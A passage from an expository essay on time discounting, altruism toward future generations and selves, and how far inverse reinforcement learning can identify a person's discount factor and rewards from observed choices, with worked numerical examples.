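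The two columns can differ even more. Sáez-Martí and Weibull consider people who value their descendants' welfare in proportion to the genes they share, giving children a weight of a half, grandchildren a quarter and so on. Such people give every later generation's consumption a weight of a half. Sáez-Martí and Weibull also show that someone who cares directly about only the next two generations, with weights of 0.6 and 0.36 on their welfare, gives more weight to her grandchildren's consumption (0.72) than to her children's (0.6).

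Some discount functions do not fit altruism. Suppose a parent gives her child's consumption a weight of 0.8 and her grandchild's a weight of zero, and the child has the same preferences. Because the parent cares about the child, who cares about the grandchild, the grandchild's consumption gets an indirect weight of 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. For the total to be zero, the parent's direct weight on the grandchild's welfare, λ₂, has to be −0.64. Sáez-Martí and Weibull call negative weights like this spite, and point out that some published models of family saving imply them. The weights 1/(1+n²) have the same problem, since they make λ₂ equal to 0.2 − 0.5², or −0.05.

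They prove that spite cannot arise if people discount each further period no more steeply than the one before, that is, if w(n)/w(n−1) never falls. Exponential discounting, present bias with b of at most 1, and hyperbolic discounting with weights of 1/(1+kn) all meet this condition. With k = 1, for example, the first two welfare weights under hyperbolic discounting are 0.5 and 0.083.

An observer can therefore sometimes reject the altruistic reading if we rule out spite towards oneself, but she can't confirm it. Each set of overall weights corresponds to exactly one set of welfare weights, so a person who discounts her own later rewards will always make the same choices as a person who cares about her later selves with the corresponding welfare weights.

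In Galperti and Strulovici's more general theory, if Olga's concern has diminishing returns, a loss to one later generation makes her more willing to give up consumption for others. Fixed discount weights cannot explain this. But Galperti and Strulovici also prove that preferences of this kind always have an equivalent description in terms of each generation's consumption alone, so evidence of changing weights would count against simple discounting without showing that anyone cares about a later self's welfare. Such evidence may be common. They cite an analysis of 97 experimental subjects in which only about a third chose consistently with either exponential discounting or present bias. Any fixed set of weights requires treating different dates separately, and about half the subjects did not.

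### One agent for all generations

Barro's result lets economists replace a chain of families with a single representative agent who lives forever. Climate economists commonly use such an agent to decide how much people today should give up for the future. In *Trading off generations*, Schneider, Traeger and Winkler (2012) argue that using this agent conflates people's impatience about their own lives with society's view of fairness between generations.

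The agent's discounting greatly affects policy. In William Nordhaus's climate model, an agent with a pure time preference of 1.5 percent a year (γ of about 0.985) would cut emissions by 14 percent in 2010–2019 and tax carbon at $35 a ton. Nordhaus chose his values to match market data. In his 2007 review for the British government, Nicholas Stern chose a rate of 0.1 percent on ethical grounds and also assumed a greater willingness to shift consumption between dates. With Stern's values in the same model, the agent would cut emissions by 53 percent and set the tax at $360.

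Schneider and colleagues examine what market data would show if people saved only for their own old age and left no bequests. They base this assumption on studies that found weak altruistic bequest motives. In their model, households live for 50 years as adults. With an interest rate of 5.5 percent, growth of 2 percent and Nordhaus's value for the willingness to shift consumption over time, the representative agent appears to have a pure time preference of 1.5 percent. But the households that produce the data have a rate of −5.3 percent, meaning that they would value later rewards more than present ones. Schneider and colleagues doubt Nordhaus's value because it implies this negative rate. With a higher value from research on asset prices, the agent's rate is 4.2 percent and the households' is 1.9 percent.

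The agent looks more impatient than the households in both cases because average consumption doesn't follow the path of any one life. The model's equations imply that each household's consumption grows by about 5.4 percent a year. But households die when they are consuming most, and young ones who consume much less replace them, so the average grows by only 2 percent. Someone who mistook the average for one person's consumption would see a person who earns 5.5 percent on her savings but postpones little of her consumption, and would conclude that she was impatient.

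In this model the interest rate doesn't measure how much households care about later generations, because they save nothing for those generations. Households may still care, and Schneider and colleagues suggest looking for other evidence, such as votes on long-term public investments.

Separating the two kinds of discounting also reveals a conflict, not visible with a single agent, between treating generations equally and treating people alive today equally. Suppose a planner gives every person's lifetime welfare equal weight, regardless of when they are born, and respects people's own discounting of their later years, with γ = 0.98 (own example). The rewards of someone aged 80 today then have a weight of 0.98⁶⁰, or about 0.30, relative to those of someone aged 20. To weight the two equally, the planner would have to discount the welfare of people born later at the same 2 percent a year,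 so future generations would count for less. The conflict practically disappears only if both discount rates are close to zero.

Schneider and colleagues find the second option appealing where there are no reliable data on concern for later generations. They acknowledge that it is an ethical assumption, but consider it more transparent than inferring the planner's rate from the market. They also prove that a government generally cannot achieve the planner's preferred distribution if it can tax only wages and interest, at rates that don't depend on age.

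Models of parents and children often involve a related merger. Córdoba and Ripoll (2018) note in *The Elasticity of Intergenerational Substitution, Parental Altruism, and Fertility Choice* that these models usually use one parameter for both people's willingness to shift consumption between periods of their own lives and their willingness to shift it between themselves and their children. Córdoba and Ripoll use a separate parameter for each. An observer who uses a single parameter in effect assumes that a parent treats her child as a continuation of herself.

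### Is a future self another person?

One might object that Marta at 30 and Marta at 60 are the same person, unlike Olga and Vera. When the younger Marta saves for retirement, she gives nothing away, because she expects to spend the money herself. The older Marta will remember earning it and will have the same body. Concern for her is ordinary prudence, and calling it altruism seems to stretch the word to cover any interest in the future.

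One reply is that the mathematics requires only a decision-maker at each date who has preferences about what follows, and the decision-makers can all be the same person at different times. Galperti and Strulovici quote the economist Robert Strotz, who wrote in 1955 that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". They explain that for one person, direct altruism means that the present self cares about her future selves and expects them to do the same. Sáez-Martí and Weibull argue that a rational person should respect her future selves' preferences. They describe someone who cares about her future rewards but ignores how her future selves will view their own prospects as suffering from "second-order myopia".

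This reply is a better defence of the equations than of the word "altruism". If the equations apply equally well to one person and to many, then a good fit to someone's choices is no evidence that she regards her future self as someone else.

The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Galperti and Strulovici cite, argued that what matters in survival is psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, which can be stronger or weaker. If Marta at 60 will share few of these connections with Marta at 30, it makes more sense for the younger Marta to care about her somewhat as she would about another person.

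Yet the model also depends on where one self ends and the next begins, and selves, unlike generations, have no natural length. In an example from Sáez-Martí and Weibull, a person's discounting includes a one-off drop by the factor b for anything at least a year away. If she makes decisions once a year, her weights are bγ, bγ² and so on, and she is altruistic towards all her future selves. If she makes them every six months, the first two weights are √γ and bγ. The formula then gives the self a year ahead a welfare weight of bγ − γ, which is −0.285 for b = 0.7 and γ = 0.95. Dividing the year in two changes her label from altruistic to spiteful, even though her feelings about the same stretch of time have not changed. It is hard to believe that either label describes what she feels about herself next year.

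The label still affects the result when a system corrects for impatience, as it did with Petra. A parent who gives each generation 0.4 times the weight of the one before gives the tenth a weight of about 0.0001. The system keeps that weight if the 0.4 measures her love for her child, but raises it to 1 if she is merely impatient.

Economists often correct present bias by setting b to 1 and leaving γ unchanged, which raises a similar problem. Galperti and Strulovici prove that this is the same as adding up the welfare of every self, with a weight of [γ(1−b)]ⁿ on the self n periods ahead. For b = 0.7 and γ = 0.95, the weights are 1 for the present self, 0.285 for the next and 0.081 for the one after. The later selves' weights are added to the concern that the present self already has for them. So the correction may remove a mistake, or it may overrule the present self in favour of the later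 ones. Galperti and Strulovici lean towards the second view. They argue that inconsistency alone is a weaker reason for intervening than economists usually suppose, because direct altruism leads to inconsistent plans without any irrationality.

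## What does behaviour reveal when the discount rate is unknown?

The observer of Marta's garden knew that her discount factor was 0.9 and still could not tell her from Ines. Real observers rarely know the discount factor, and want to infer both what a person wants and how heavily she discounts it from a record of her choices. The economists John Rust, in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, in 2002, showed that this record is not enough, because some reward function fits the choices perfectly whatever discount factor the observer assumes. To learn the discount factor, the observer has to know something about the rewards beforehand.

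### Why every discount factor fits

The proof is short. Write π(a|s) for the probability that a person takes action a in state s, and V(s) for the total discounted reward she can expect from state s onwards. With β = 1 and the "soft" way of valuing the future, the softmax formula becomes π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). Q(s,a) is the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state s′, or r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)], where E averages over the states the action may lead to. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

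r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

A long enough record reveals π and where each action leads, but it doesn't reveal V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that V can be any function. For each γ and each V, the formula gives exactly one reward function under which the person has value function V and makes the observed choices. Adding γE[V(s′)] to both sides shows this, because it gives Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s). Since the probabilities sum to 1, exp Q(s,a) summed over actions equals exp V(s), so V is the value function that these rewards produce.

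The simplest choice is V = 0 everywhere, which makes the reward log π(a|s) whatever γ is. Marta's rewards are then −0.33 for digging, −1.28 for the lake and 0 for the apples. Someone with these rewards plants 72 percent of the time however patient she is, because she values nothing that happens after Saturday.

Economists often narrow the possibilities by fixing the reward of one reference action in every state. In a model of bus maintenance, for example, the reference action might be replacing the engine, at a known price. Kang proves that fixing these rewards determines all the others once γ is given. But it does not determine γ, as Abbring and Daljord (2019) show in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Every γ from 0 up to (but not including) 1 still has its own reward function that fits the data exactly.

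### Potential shaping

The same formula explains why Marta and Ines behave alike. Take two reward functions that fit the same choices at the same γ and subtract one from the other. The term log π cancels, which leaves

r₂(s,a) − r₁(s,a) = Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

where Φ, the potential, is the difference between the two value functions. This is potential shaping. It works like a loan at the person's own discount rate, in that she receives some reward earlier and pays it back later with interest. Along any path the repayments cancel, and the total changes only by Φ at the starting state. Every plan from that state gains the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

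Potential shaping turns Marta's reward function into Ines's if Φ is 0 for the bare garden and, for each later state, minus the value of the harvests still to come. One year after planting, that value is 4.39, so the reward for digging rises by 0.9 × 4.39, or 3.95, from Marta's −2 to Ines's 1.95. In the third year Φ is −5.42, and in the fourth it is −3.80, so the harvest reward changes by −5.42 + 0.9 × 3.80 = −2, which reduces it to zero. As long as γ and the environment stay fixed, potential shaping is the only change to the reward function that leaves softmax behaviour unchanged.

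### Lengthening the wait

Some knowledge of the rewards can make γ identifiable. For example, Jonas can have a dinner now, worth 1 to him, or a trip next year, worth x. He chooses each half the time, so γx = 1. An observer who knows x can work out γ, but one who doesn't cannot tell whether Jonas has γ = 0.5 and would get 2 from the trip, or has γ = 0.9 and would get about 1.11.

Now the organisers postpone the trip by a year, and nothing else happens in the extra year. The trip is worth γ²x, which equals γ because γx = 1. The probability that Jonas chooses it becomes

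1/(1 + exp(1 − γ))

The new choice rate is 0.378 if γ = 0.5 and 0.475 if γ = 0.9, so we can infer his discount factor from it and then calculate x.

The trip could just as well be a present for Jonas's sister. Then x would be λ times what the trip is worth to her, and the observer could learn from the postponement how Jonas discounts her trip without knowing λ, much as a second delay would distinguish the rows of Petra's table.

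The method depends on the extra year having no reward of its own. Suppose Jonas has γ = 0.9 but finds waiting tedious, so the year has a reward of −0.44. The postponed trip is then worth 0.9 × (1 − 0.44), or about 0.5, and he looks like someone with γ = 0.5. If he enjoyed looking forward to the trip and the year had a reward of 0.11, he would appear not to discount at all. An observer who allows the waiting year to have any reward can't rule out any γ, which is the earlier negative result.

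The observer also has to know that the dinner is worth 1, on the scale where β = 1. If its value is some unknown c, the postponement changes the log odds from 0 to −c(1 − γ), and a small change could mean either a patient person or a dinner he cares little about. A second postponement solves this. It brings the log odds to −c(1 − γ²), and dividing the second figure by the first gives 1 + γ. (This assumes exponential discounting, since a hyperbolic discounter would produce a different ratio.)

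Identifying the discount factor also depends on the softmax assumption. Abbring and Daljord point out that if the hidden shocks behind people's choices can have almost any distribution, every discount factor again becomes possible. Even when all the assumptions hold, a precise estimate requires many choices. Jonas would choose the postponed trip 48.7 percent of the time with γ = 0.95 and 47.5 percent with γ = 0.9, and it takes about 6,400 choices for that gap to reach two standard errors.

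### Exclusion restrictions

Postponing the trip changes Jonas's future payoffs but not his present ones. Economists call the assumption that a variable works this way an exclusion restriction, and they have long looked for such variables in ordinary data. Abbring and Daljord discuss a study of American drug insurance under which patients paid 25 percent of their costs until the year's spending reached $2,510, and then paid the full price until it reached $5,726. A prescription costs a patient the same today whether she has spent $1,500 or $2,400, but at $2,400 it leaves her closer to paying the full price. If patients near the limit cut back late in the year, they must be looking ahead. In a similar study of petrol stations, drivers bought more often as they neared a reward on their loyalty cards.

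Abbring and Daljord turn this intuition into an equation. Compare two states in which an action has the same immediate reward. The log odds of choosing it over the reference action can then differ between the states only because of what comes afterwards:

difference in log odds = γ × G(γ)

Here G(γ) is the difference between the two states in how much the action adds to next period's expected value, relative to the reference action. The equation is called a moment condition. The observer can calculate G for any trial value of γ from the choice and transition probabilities, without knowing any other rewards, and then look for the values of γ at which the two sides of the equation are equal.

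#### When there is one answer

The simplest cases are renewal problems, in which one action erases the effects of the past. The classic example is Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses. Zurcher could keep running a bus or replace its engine, which reset the mileage to zero. The future after a replacement doesn't depend on the old mileage, so only the next period matters for the comparison, and G no longer depends on γ.

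Suppose, using invented figures, that a bus at mileage A this month will be at mileage C next month, where Zurcher replaces 5 percent of engines, and a bus at B will be at D, where he replaces 20 percent. By the softmax formula, minus the log of the replacement probability measures how much better off he is with a choice than if he had to replace the engine at once. This is 3.00 at C and 1.61 at D, a difference of 1.39. If running costs this month are the same at A and B, the log odds of keeping the engine should differ by 1.39γ. If he replaces 4 percent of engines at A and 14 percent at B, the log odds are 3.18 and 1.82, which differ by 1.36, so γ is about 0.98 a month.

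If he replaced 12 percent at B instead of 14, the estimate would be 0.86, and the weight over a year would be 0.15 instead of 0.81. Small errors in measured choices can therefore produce large errors in the weight given to long delays. Abbring and Daljord also consider the restriction questionable for Zurcher, because running costs may well rise with mileage.

Problems in which one action rules out any further choices, such as a firm's decision to close for good, have a single answer for the same reason. The same is true if firms can re-enter the market at a cost. If entry and exit were both free, each firm would maximise only this period's profit, and its choices would contain no information about γ.

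Behaviour can also identify a single discount factor without such a reset. In a simplified model of women's work, novices and learners earn the same, but a learner is closer to the higher pay of experienced workers and may lose skills if she does not work. Novices work 44 percent of the time and learners 56 percent. This gap should widen as the women become more patient, so only one discount factor fits it, the 0.80 that Abbring and Daljord had put into the model.

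#### Why there are usually several

In general, G depends on γ, because next period's value includes everything after it. The same difference in behaviour can therefore come from an impatient person whose options differ a lot next period or from a patient person for whom the differences largely even out in the long run. Abbring and Daljord give an example with three states in which a person takes an action 50 percent of the time in one state and 49 percent in another, although its immediate reward is the same in both. Both γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95 exactly explain the resulting difference of 0.04 in log odds. Their figures imply that G is about 0.12 when γ = 0.34 and 0.04 when γ = 0.95, so γG is about 0.04 in both cases.

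They prove that the set of possible discount factors is finite once we exclude values arbitrarily close to 1. The right-hand side of the moment condition is a power series in γ, so it can equal the left-hand side only at isolated points, unless the two sides are equal for every γ. A mild condition rules out that exception: either the person behaves differently in the two states, or the states offer different prospects even to someone who looks only one period ahead.

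This result corrected a common belief that any variable affecting only the future was enough to determine γ. Magnac and Thesmar, whom researchers often cited for this belief, had proved that γ is unique under a different restriction. Their restriction concerns a "current value" that itself includes discounted future payoffs, and it is hard to think of a natural experiment that would satisfy it.

A known end date helps identify γ, because choices in the last period depend only on immediate rewards. If rewards are the same in the period before, any change in behaviour between the two periods reveals γ. If the comparison starts earlier, more values of γ can fit the behaviour, up to one for each remaining period.

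A second exclusion restriction can also rule out false values of γ. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, the first restriction allows γ to be 0.17 or 0.90 and the second allows 0.07 or 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. With a finite sample, the two restrictions no longer give exactly the same value. In their illustration, one gives 0.16 and 0.91 and the other gives 0.25 and 0.68, and the estimate consists of two separate ranges, from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.79 to 0.91. An analyst who reported a single number might well choose one from the wrong range.

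#### Testing the assumption

If a model can fit any record of choices, no record can show that it is false. Adding an exclusion restriction makes the model testable, because there may be no γ between 0 and 1 that satisfies the moment condition. If Zurcher replaced 16 percent of engines at B, for instance, γ would have to be 1.10. The observer would then know that running costs differ between A and B or that some other part of the model is false.

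A false restriction can still pass the test. If running costs at B were really higher, and Zurcher replaced 14 percent of engines there partly for that reason, the observer would still calculate 0.98 and see no sign of a mistake. More data of the same kind would not help, because the model with γ = 0.98 would fit them perfectly, so the observer has to justify the restriction from knowledge of buses.

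### The same rewards under two discount factors

Cao and colleagues ask whether an observer can determine a reward function r from choices made with that same function under two different, known discount factors. Each set of choices gives its own version of the formula for r, with its own unknown V, and the two versions must agree for every state and action. With three states and two actions, this gives six equations for six unknown values. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no choices, so the equations can determine r only up to a constant. The equations generally do determine r to that extent, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition for this when the two sets of choices come from different people.

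The garden example shows why a second discount factor helps. Suppose there is an 11 percent chance each year that the landlord will end the lease. This lowers the weight on a harvest t years away from 0.9^t to about 0.8^t. Planting is then worth only 0.50 to Marta, so she plants 38 percent of the time. Ines gets all her reward from digging, so she still plants 72 percent of the time.

But the observer has to know both discount factors, not just the ratio between them. If Marta's own γ were unknown, her planting rates of 72 percent under a secure lease and 38 percent under an insecure one would also fit a woman with γ = 1, a reward of −1.95 for digging and a reward of 1.30 for each harvest. So the theorem solves the problem of the unknown V but not that of the unknown γ.

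Cao and colleagues prove a similar result for one reward function in two sufficiently different environments, such as the garden with and without the planting machine. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the environments are too similar for identification if potential shaping in the first and some other potential shaping in the second could turn the true reward function into the same false one. A second garden with slower-growing trees might therefore distinguish two candidate reward functions, but changing only the colour of the fence would not.

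### What a wrong assumption costs

Most researchers avoid this problem by assuming a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95, and then inferring the rewards. Abbring and Daljord object that this choice often lacks an economic justification, and that estimates of people's discount factors vary substantially between populations and kinds of choice. Some methods fix the discount factor implicitly. Cao and colleagues note that a common version of maximum-entropy IRL in effect treats the person as caring only about immediate rewards. Applying it to Marta would produce a description that fits Ines instead.

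Potential shaping is harmless in the environment where the rewards were learned, but only while the observer's γ is correct. Suppose the observer assumes that Marta's γ is 0.8 when it is really 0.9. One reward function that fits her choices gives 4.45 for digging and −2 for each harvest, as if she liked digging and disliked harvesting. At γ = 0.8, these rewards make planting worth 1.95, as it should be. If the observer later learns Marta's true discount factor and combines it with these rewards, planting is worth only 0.50, and a system acting for her would send her to the lake. In the loan analogy, the repayments cancel the loan only at the discount rate the observer used to set them. The error has no limit, because a reward function with an even lower harvest reward and a higher digging reward can fit her choices just as well.

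Fixing one of the rewards reduces the error. If the observer knows that digging is worth −2, each harvest has to be worth 3.16, instead of 2, to explain her planting. The system would overestimate how much she values apples by 58 percent, and might pay a neighbour far too much for a ripe crop on her behalf. An observer who overestimated her patience would underestimate how much she values them.

Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) studies such errors in general. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), examined which mismatches between the assumed and true behavioural models each kind of IRL can tolerate, but it only classed an inferred reward function as equivalent to the true one or not. The 2024 paper measures how far apart the two are, on a scale where 0 means that they rank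 all policies the same way. A behavioural model counts as robust if the inferred reward function is certain to lie within a chosen distance of the true one. Skalse and Abate apply this test to wrong parameter values, including the discount rate, and to small disturbances in the observed behaviour. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. These are worst-case results over all the reward functions allowed, so an application with strong prior knowledge may do much better.

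When demonstrations are scarce, researchers may deliberately infer rewards with a discount factor (γ) lower than the expert's. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that rewards inferred this way can work better in states the expert never visited. Too low a value leaves out consequences the expert cared about, while too high a value makes the result depend on long chains of events that a small sample covers poorly. The best value is usually in between, and the paper recommends learning it together with the reward function.

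This is sensible for getting a machine to copy an expert, but it is a poor measure of patience because the best γ depends on the amount of data. A retired investor observed for a month could receive a lower γ than the same investor observed for ten years, even though his attitude to the future had not changed.

### What recent estimators take as known

Most estimators from the past two years still take γ as an input. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) treats the reward function as the unknown and includes the discount factor and transition probabilities in the problem description. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a version of the formula for r that lets choices and rewards vary over time, then looks for a reward function with a simple structure, such as one with few non-zero entries. This can select one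 reward function, but only from the set for the given γ. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) likewise assumes that everything about the decision problem except the reward function is available.

Adversarial IRL, a 2017 method that Kang re-examines, is designed to separate the part of an apparent reward that is potential shaping from the part that would carry over to a new environment. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a machine's, and builds the potential into the classifier's formula, which already includes the discount rate γ. Kang finds that the separation works only if the reward depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic outcomes, the possible moves between states are sufficiently connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact optimum.

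Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, are the most explicit about the discount factor, γ. They treat it as known because identifying it would take additional assumptions or other sources of information. They show that, given γ, an analyst can compare how well two policies would serve a person without settling on one reward function. The analyst can use log π as the reward, because potential shaping adds the same amount to every policy's value and so leaves the difference between two policies unchanged. Identifying the rewards themselves still requires a normalisation, such as fixing the average reward in each state under a reference policy. Their confidence intervals account for errors in the estimated choice and transition probabilities, but not for uncertainty about γ.

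An analyst with such doubts can repeat the calculation for each plausible discount factor. Abbring and Daljord suggest first using the moment condition to find which discount factors the data allow, then working out the rewards and predicted choices for each. If the predictions agree, the true γ hardly matters for that decision. They are less likely to agree for distant outcomes. A benefit 50 years away has a weight of 0.36 at γ = 0.98 and 0.08 at γ = 0.95, so a plan that looks worthwhile at the first value can look wasteful at the second.

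## What changes when people discount hyperbolically?

Exponential discounters do not change their plans merely because time passes. If Marta decides on Monday to plant her tree on Saturday, she will still want to plant it on Saturday unless she learns something new. Many people's preferences do change as time passes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. On the thirtieth day, she switches to wanting the $100 immediately.

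Hyperbolic discounting predicts preference reversals because the weights 1/(1+kt) fall steeply at first and then level off. Even an observer who knows k exactly must also work out whether the person anticipates her own reversals.

### Joining a gym

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the problem with a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising in the next period has a reward of −16, and the benefit in the period after that is 30. The person can go home instead of joining, or instead of exercising, for a reward of 0. She discounts by D(t) = 1/(1+t), which is hyperbolic discounting with k = 1. Before she joins, the whole plan is worth

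−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so it beats going home. Once she has joined, the exercise is immediate and the benefit is one period away. Carrying on is now worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

and she would rather go home, although her rewards have not changed. An exponential discounter could not reverse in this way. Before joining, she would value the exercise and its benefit at γ(−16 + 30γ), and after joining at −16 + 30γ, which always has the same sign. Skalse and Abate credit Robert Strotz with a proof that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces reversals.

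When preferences reverse, "the best action" has no single meaning, so Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent. A resolute agent makes the plan that looks best at the start and keeps to it, whatever she comes to prefer later. She joins and exercises. A naive agent takes the first step of the plan that looks best now, then plans afresh at the next step, never expecting to change her mind. She pays to join, then goes home without exercising. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts what she will do later and chooses the best action given that prediction. She knows she would not exercise, so she never joins. Under the weights that apply at the start, these outcomes are worth 1, −1 and 0 respectively. Under exponential discounting, all three agents would behave identically.

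### What their choices reveal

Skalse and Abate turn each kind of agent into a behavioural model by applying a softmax to her own version of Q. With β = 1, the gym example gives these probabilities (own calculation):

| Agent | Joins | Exercises, once she has joined |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 73% | 88% |
| Naive | 73% | 27% |
| Sophisticated | 27% | 27% |

Their Theorems 6 and 7 describe how much an observer can learn from such probabilities about a sophisticated or a naive agent. Two reward functions r₁ and r₂ produce the same behaviour if and only if, in every state,

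Q₂(s,a) = Q₁(s,a) + Φ(s)

where both Qs are those of the agent in question. Skalse and Abate call the corresponding changes to r naive and sophisticated potential shaping, after the version that turned Marta's rewards into Ines's. They found no simple formula for them, but for any Φ an observer can construct a suitable r₂ by working backwards from the last state.

Suppose Hanna and Rosa are both naive (our own example). Hanna has the rewards in the gym example. Rosa likes having a membership card but gets no benefit from exercise, so her rewards are 1 for joining, −1 for exercising and 0 afterwards. Although their rewards differ, both women join 73 percent of the time and exercise 27 percent of the time. At the gym, Hanna's later benefit of 30, which Rosa lacks, counts for half, or 15. Exercise is also 15 less unpleasant for Rosa, so the two differences cancel. When the women decide whether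 to join, the same differences are worth −10 and +7.5. These don't cancel, so Rosa's reward for joining must also differ from Hanna's for them to behave alike.

A system meant to act on what each woman would want if she did not discount at all should get Hanna to exercise, because her plan is worth −1 − 16 + 30 = 13. Rosa should collect her card and go home. But the system cannot tell from their behaviour which woman it is dealing with.

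Theorem 9 makes this general. Let D₁ be the discount function behind the observed behaviour and D₂ the one we want to use instead. Let f and g be any two of the three behavioural models, or the same one twice. If D₁(1) ≠ D₂(1), every reward function r₁ has a partner r₂ such that

f(r₁, D₁) = f(r₂, D₁), but g(r₁, D₂) ≠ g(r₂, D₂)

The two reward functions predict the same behaviour under the person's own discounting and different behaviour under the new discounting. If the new discounting is exponential with γ ≠ D₁(1), we can also choose r₂ so that its best policy differs from that of r₁. The theorem requires the environment to be episodic (certain to end within a fixed number of steps) and non-trivial (some action affects the chance of reaching some state before the end). Nearly all environments are non-trivial.

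Theorem 8 covers discount functions that agree at one period but differ at some longer delay that the number of states allows. It guarantees the problem in some episodic environment, but not in every non-trivial one. Skalse and Abate prove it with a choice between two branches. They add x to the immediate reward on one branch and x/D₁(t) to a reward t periods away on the other. Under D₁, both branches gain x in value, so the person chooses as before. For example, if D₁(t) = 1/(1+t) and the delay is ten periods, we could add 1 now and 11 later. Someone with γ = 0.95 would value that 11 at about 6.6, and a large enough x would change her choice.

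Both theorems also apply when D₁ and D₂ are exponential with different discount factors, as when Marta's observer assumed 0.8 instead of 0.9. This mismatch is harder to avoid with a hyperbolic discounter, because anyone who wants to give her a plan she will never want to abandon has to replace her discount function with an exponential one, and no γ matches hers at every delay. For example, a γ of 0.5 agrees with 1/(1+t) after one period but gives 0.25 instead of 0.33 after two.

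So even unlimited observation of a person's impatient behaviour may not reveal what she would want without her impatience. But the theorems allow any reward function, and outside knowledge can rule many out. If a doctor could tell the observer that Hanna's benefit is worth 30 to her, the observer could infer from the rates at which she joins and exercises that her other two rewards are −1 and −16.

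### End dates and unknown discounting

The restriction to episodic environments keeps values finite. A reward of 1 every year for ever is worth 20 to someone with γ = 0.95. Under the hyperbolic discount 1/(1+t), the first hundred years are worth about 5.2 and the first ten thousand about 9.8, and the total grows without limit. Two plans could then both have infinite value, with no way to rank them. Skalse and Abate extend many of their proofs to environments that are certain to end but have no maximum length. This covers someone's plans for her own life but not her concern for an endless line of descendants.

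Skalse and Abate also treat the discount function as known, and leave the consequences of assuming a wrong one to later work. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) studies what an observer can learn when the discount function is unknown. Its agents are sophisticated and have present bias (b). As in the exponential case, every b and γ can fit the data without further assumptions. Two exclusion restrictions typically leave finitely many possible pairs.

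In practice, the data determine the product bγ much more precisely than either factor, because bγ is the weight a person puts on the future as a whole relative to the present. This is a problem for anyone studying the long run. The pairs b = 0.7, γ = 0.95 and b = 0.74, γ = 0.90 both give a product of about 0.67, but the first weights a reward 50 years away at 0.054 and the second at 0.004 (own example).

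*Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) argues that data on when people do a task can reveal b only if the observer assumes a particular shape for the distribution of payoffs, and that there is usually no convincing economic reason to assume one. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, offer a way to estimate the parameters of a discount function from decisions. But Skalse and Abate point out that neither this method nor earlier ones for hyperbolic discounters came with a formal account of which reward functions remain possible.

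### Inferring preferences and biases together

Evans and colleagues put everything unknown about a person into one calculation. They consider a large set of possible agents, each with its own reward function, beliefs about the world, k, β and type. The type says whether the agent discounts at all and, if so, whether it is naive or sophisticated. A naive agent predicts its next choice using today's weights, while a sophisticated one predicts it using the weights that will apply by then. Writing θ for the full description of an agent, Bayes' rule gives

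P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior P(θ) treats all values within set limits as equally likely, and a program works through a grid of combinations. An agent gains probability if it would have been likely to act as the observed person did.

The test cases are set in a small simulated town. Alice sets out along the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and eats there. An identical doughnut shop was nearer to her starting point, so her route makes little sense if she wanted doughnuts all along. Under the model, either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them at close range.

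Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the tempting shop. The model infers a balance between her discount rate, k, and the café's appeal. If she liked the café much more than doughnuts, she could have walked past them without giving in. If she didn't like it much, she would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop.

These conclusions depend on the observer's assumptions. If the two doughnut shops can differ, Alice may just prefer the second, or she may not know that the first is open. Beth may have been walking to a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

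In one case, a person makes three journeys, eating doughnuts on two and visiting the café on the other. A model without preference reversals infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The full model gives a 59 percent probability that she prefers the café.

Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges, assuming that people are good at reading each other's preferences in familiar settings. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the character was well informed and had chosen the café before. They rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of her route. Another 71 people, without that background, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The model also gave these explanations more weight.

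In the third experiment, 54 percent of 50 people thought that the person with three journeys preferred the café. The standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It is also only loosely comparable with the model's 59 percent, which is a degree of confidence rather than a share of people. If people misjudge each other's preferences, a model that matches their judgments is wrong too. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

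The method allows far fewer reward functions than Skalse and Abate's theorems do, so it can reach conclusions that the theorems seem to forbid. It assigns rewards to restaurants and assumes that those rewards stay the same from one journey to the next. Similarly, assuming that nobody enjoys joining the gym for its own sake would rule out Rosa.

### When a bias helps and when it misleads

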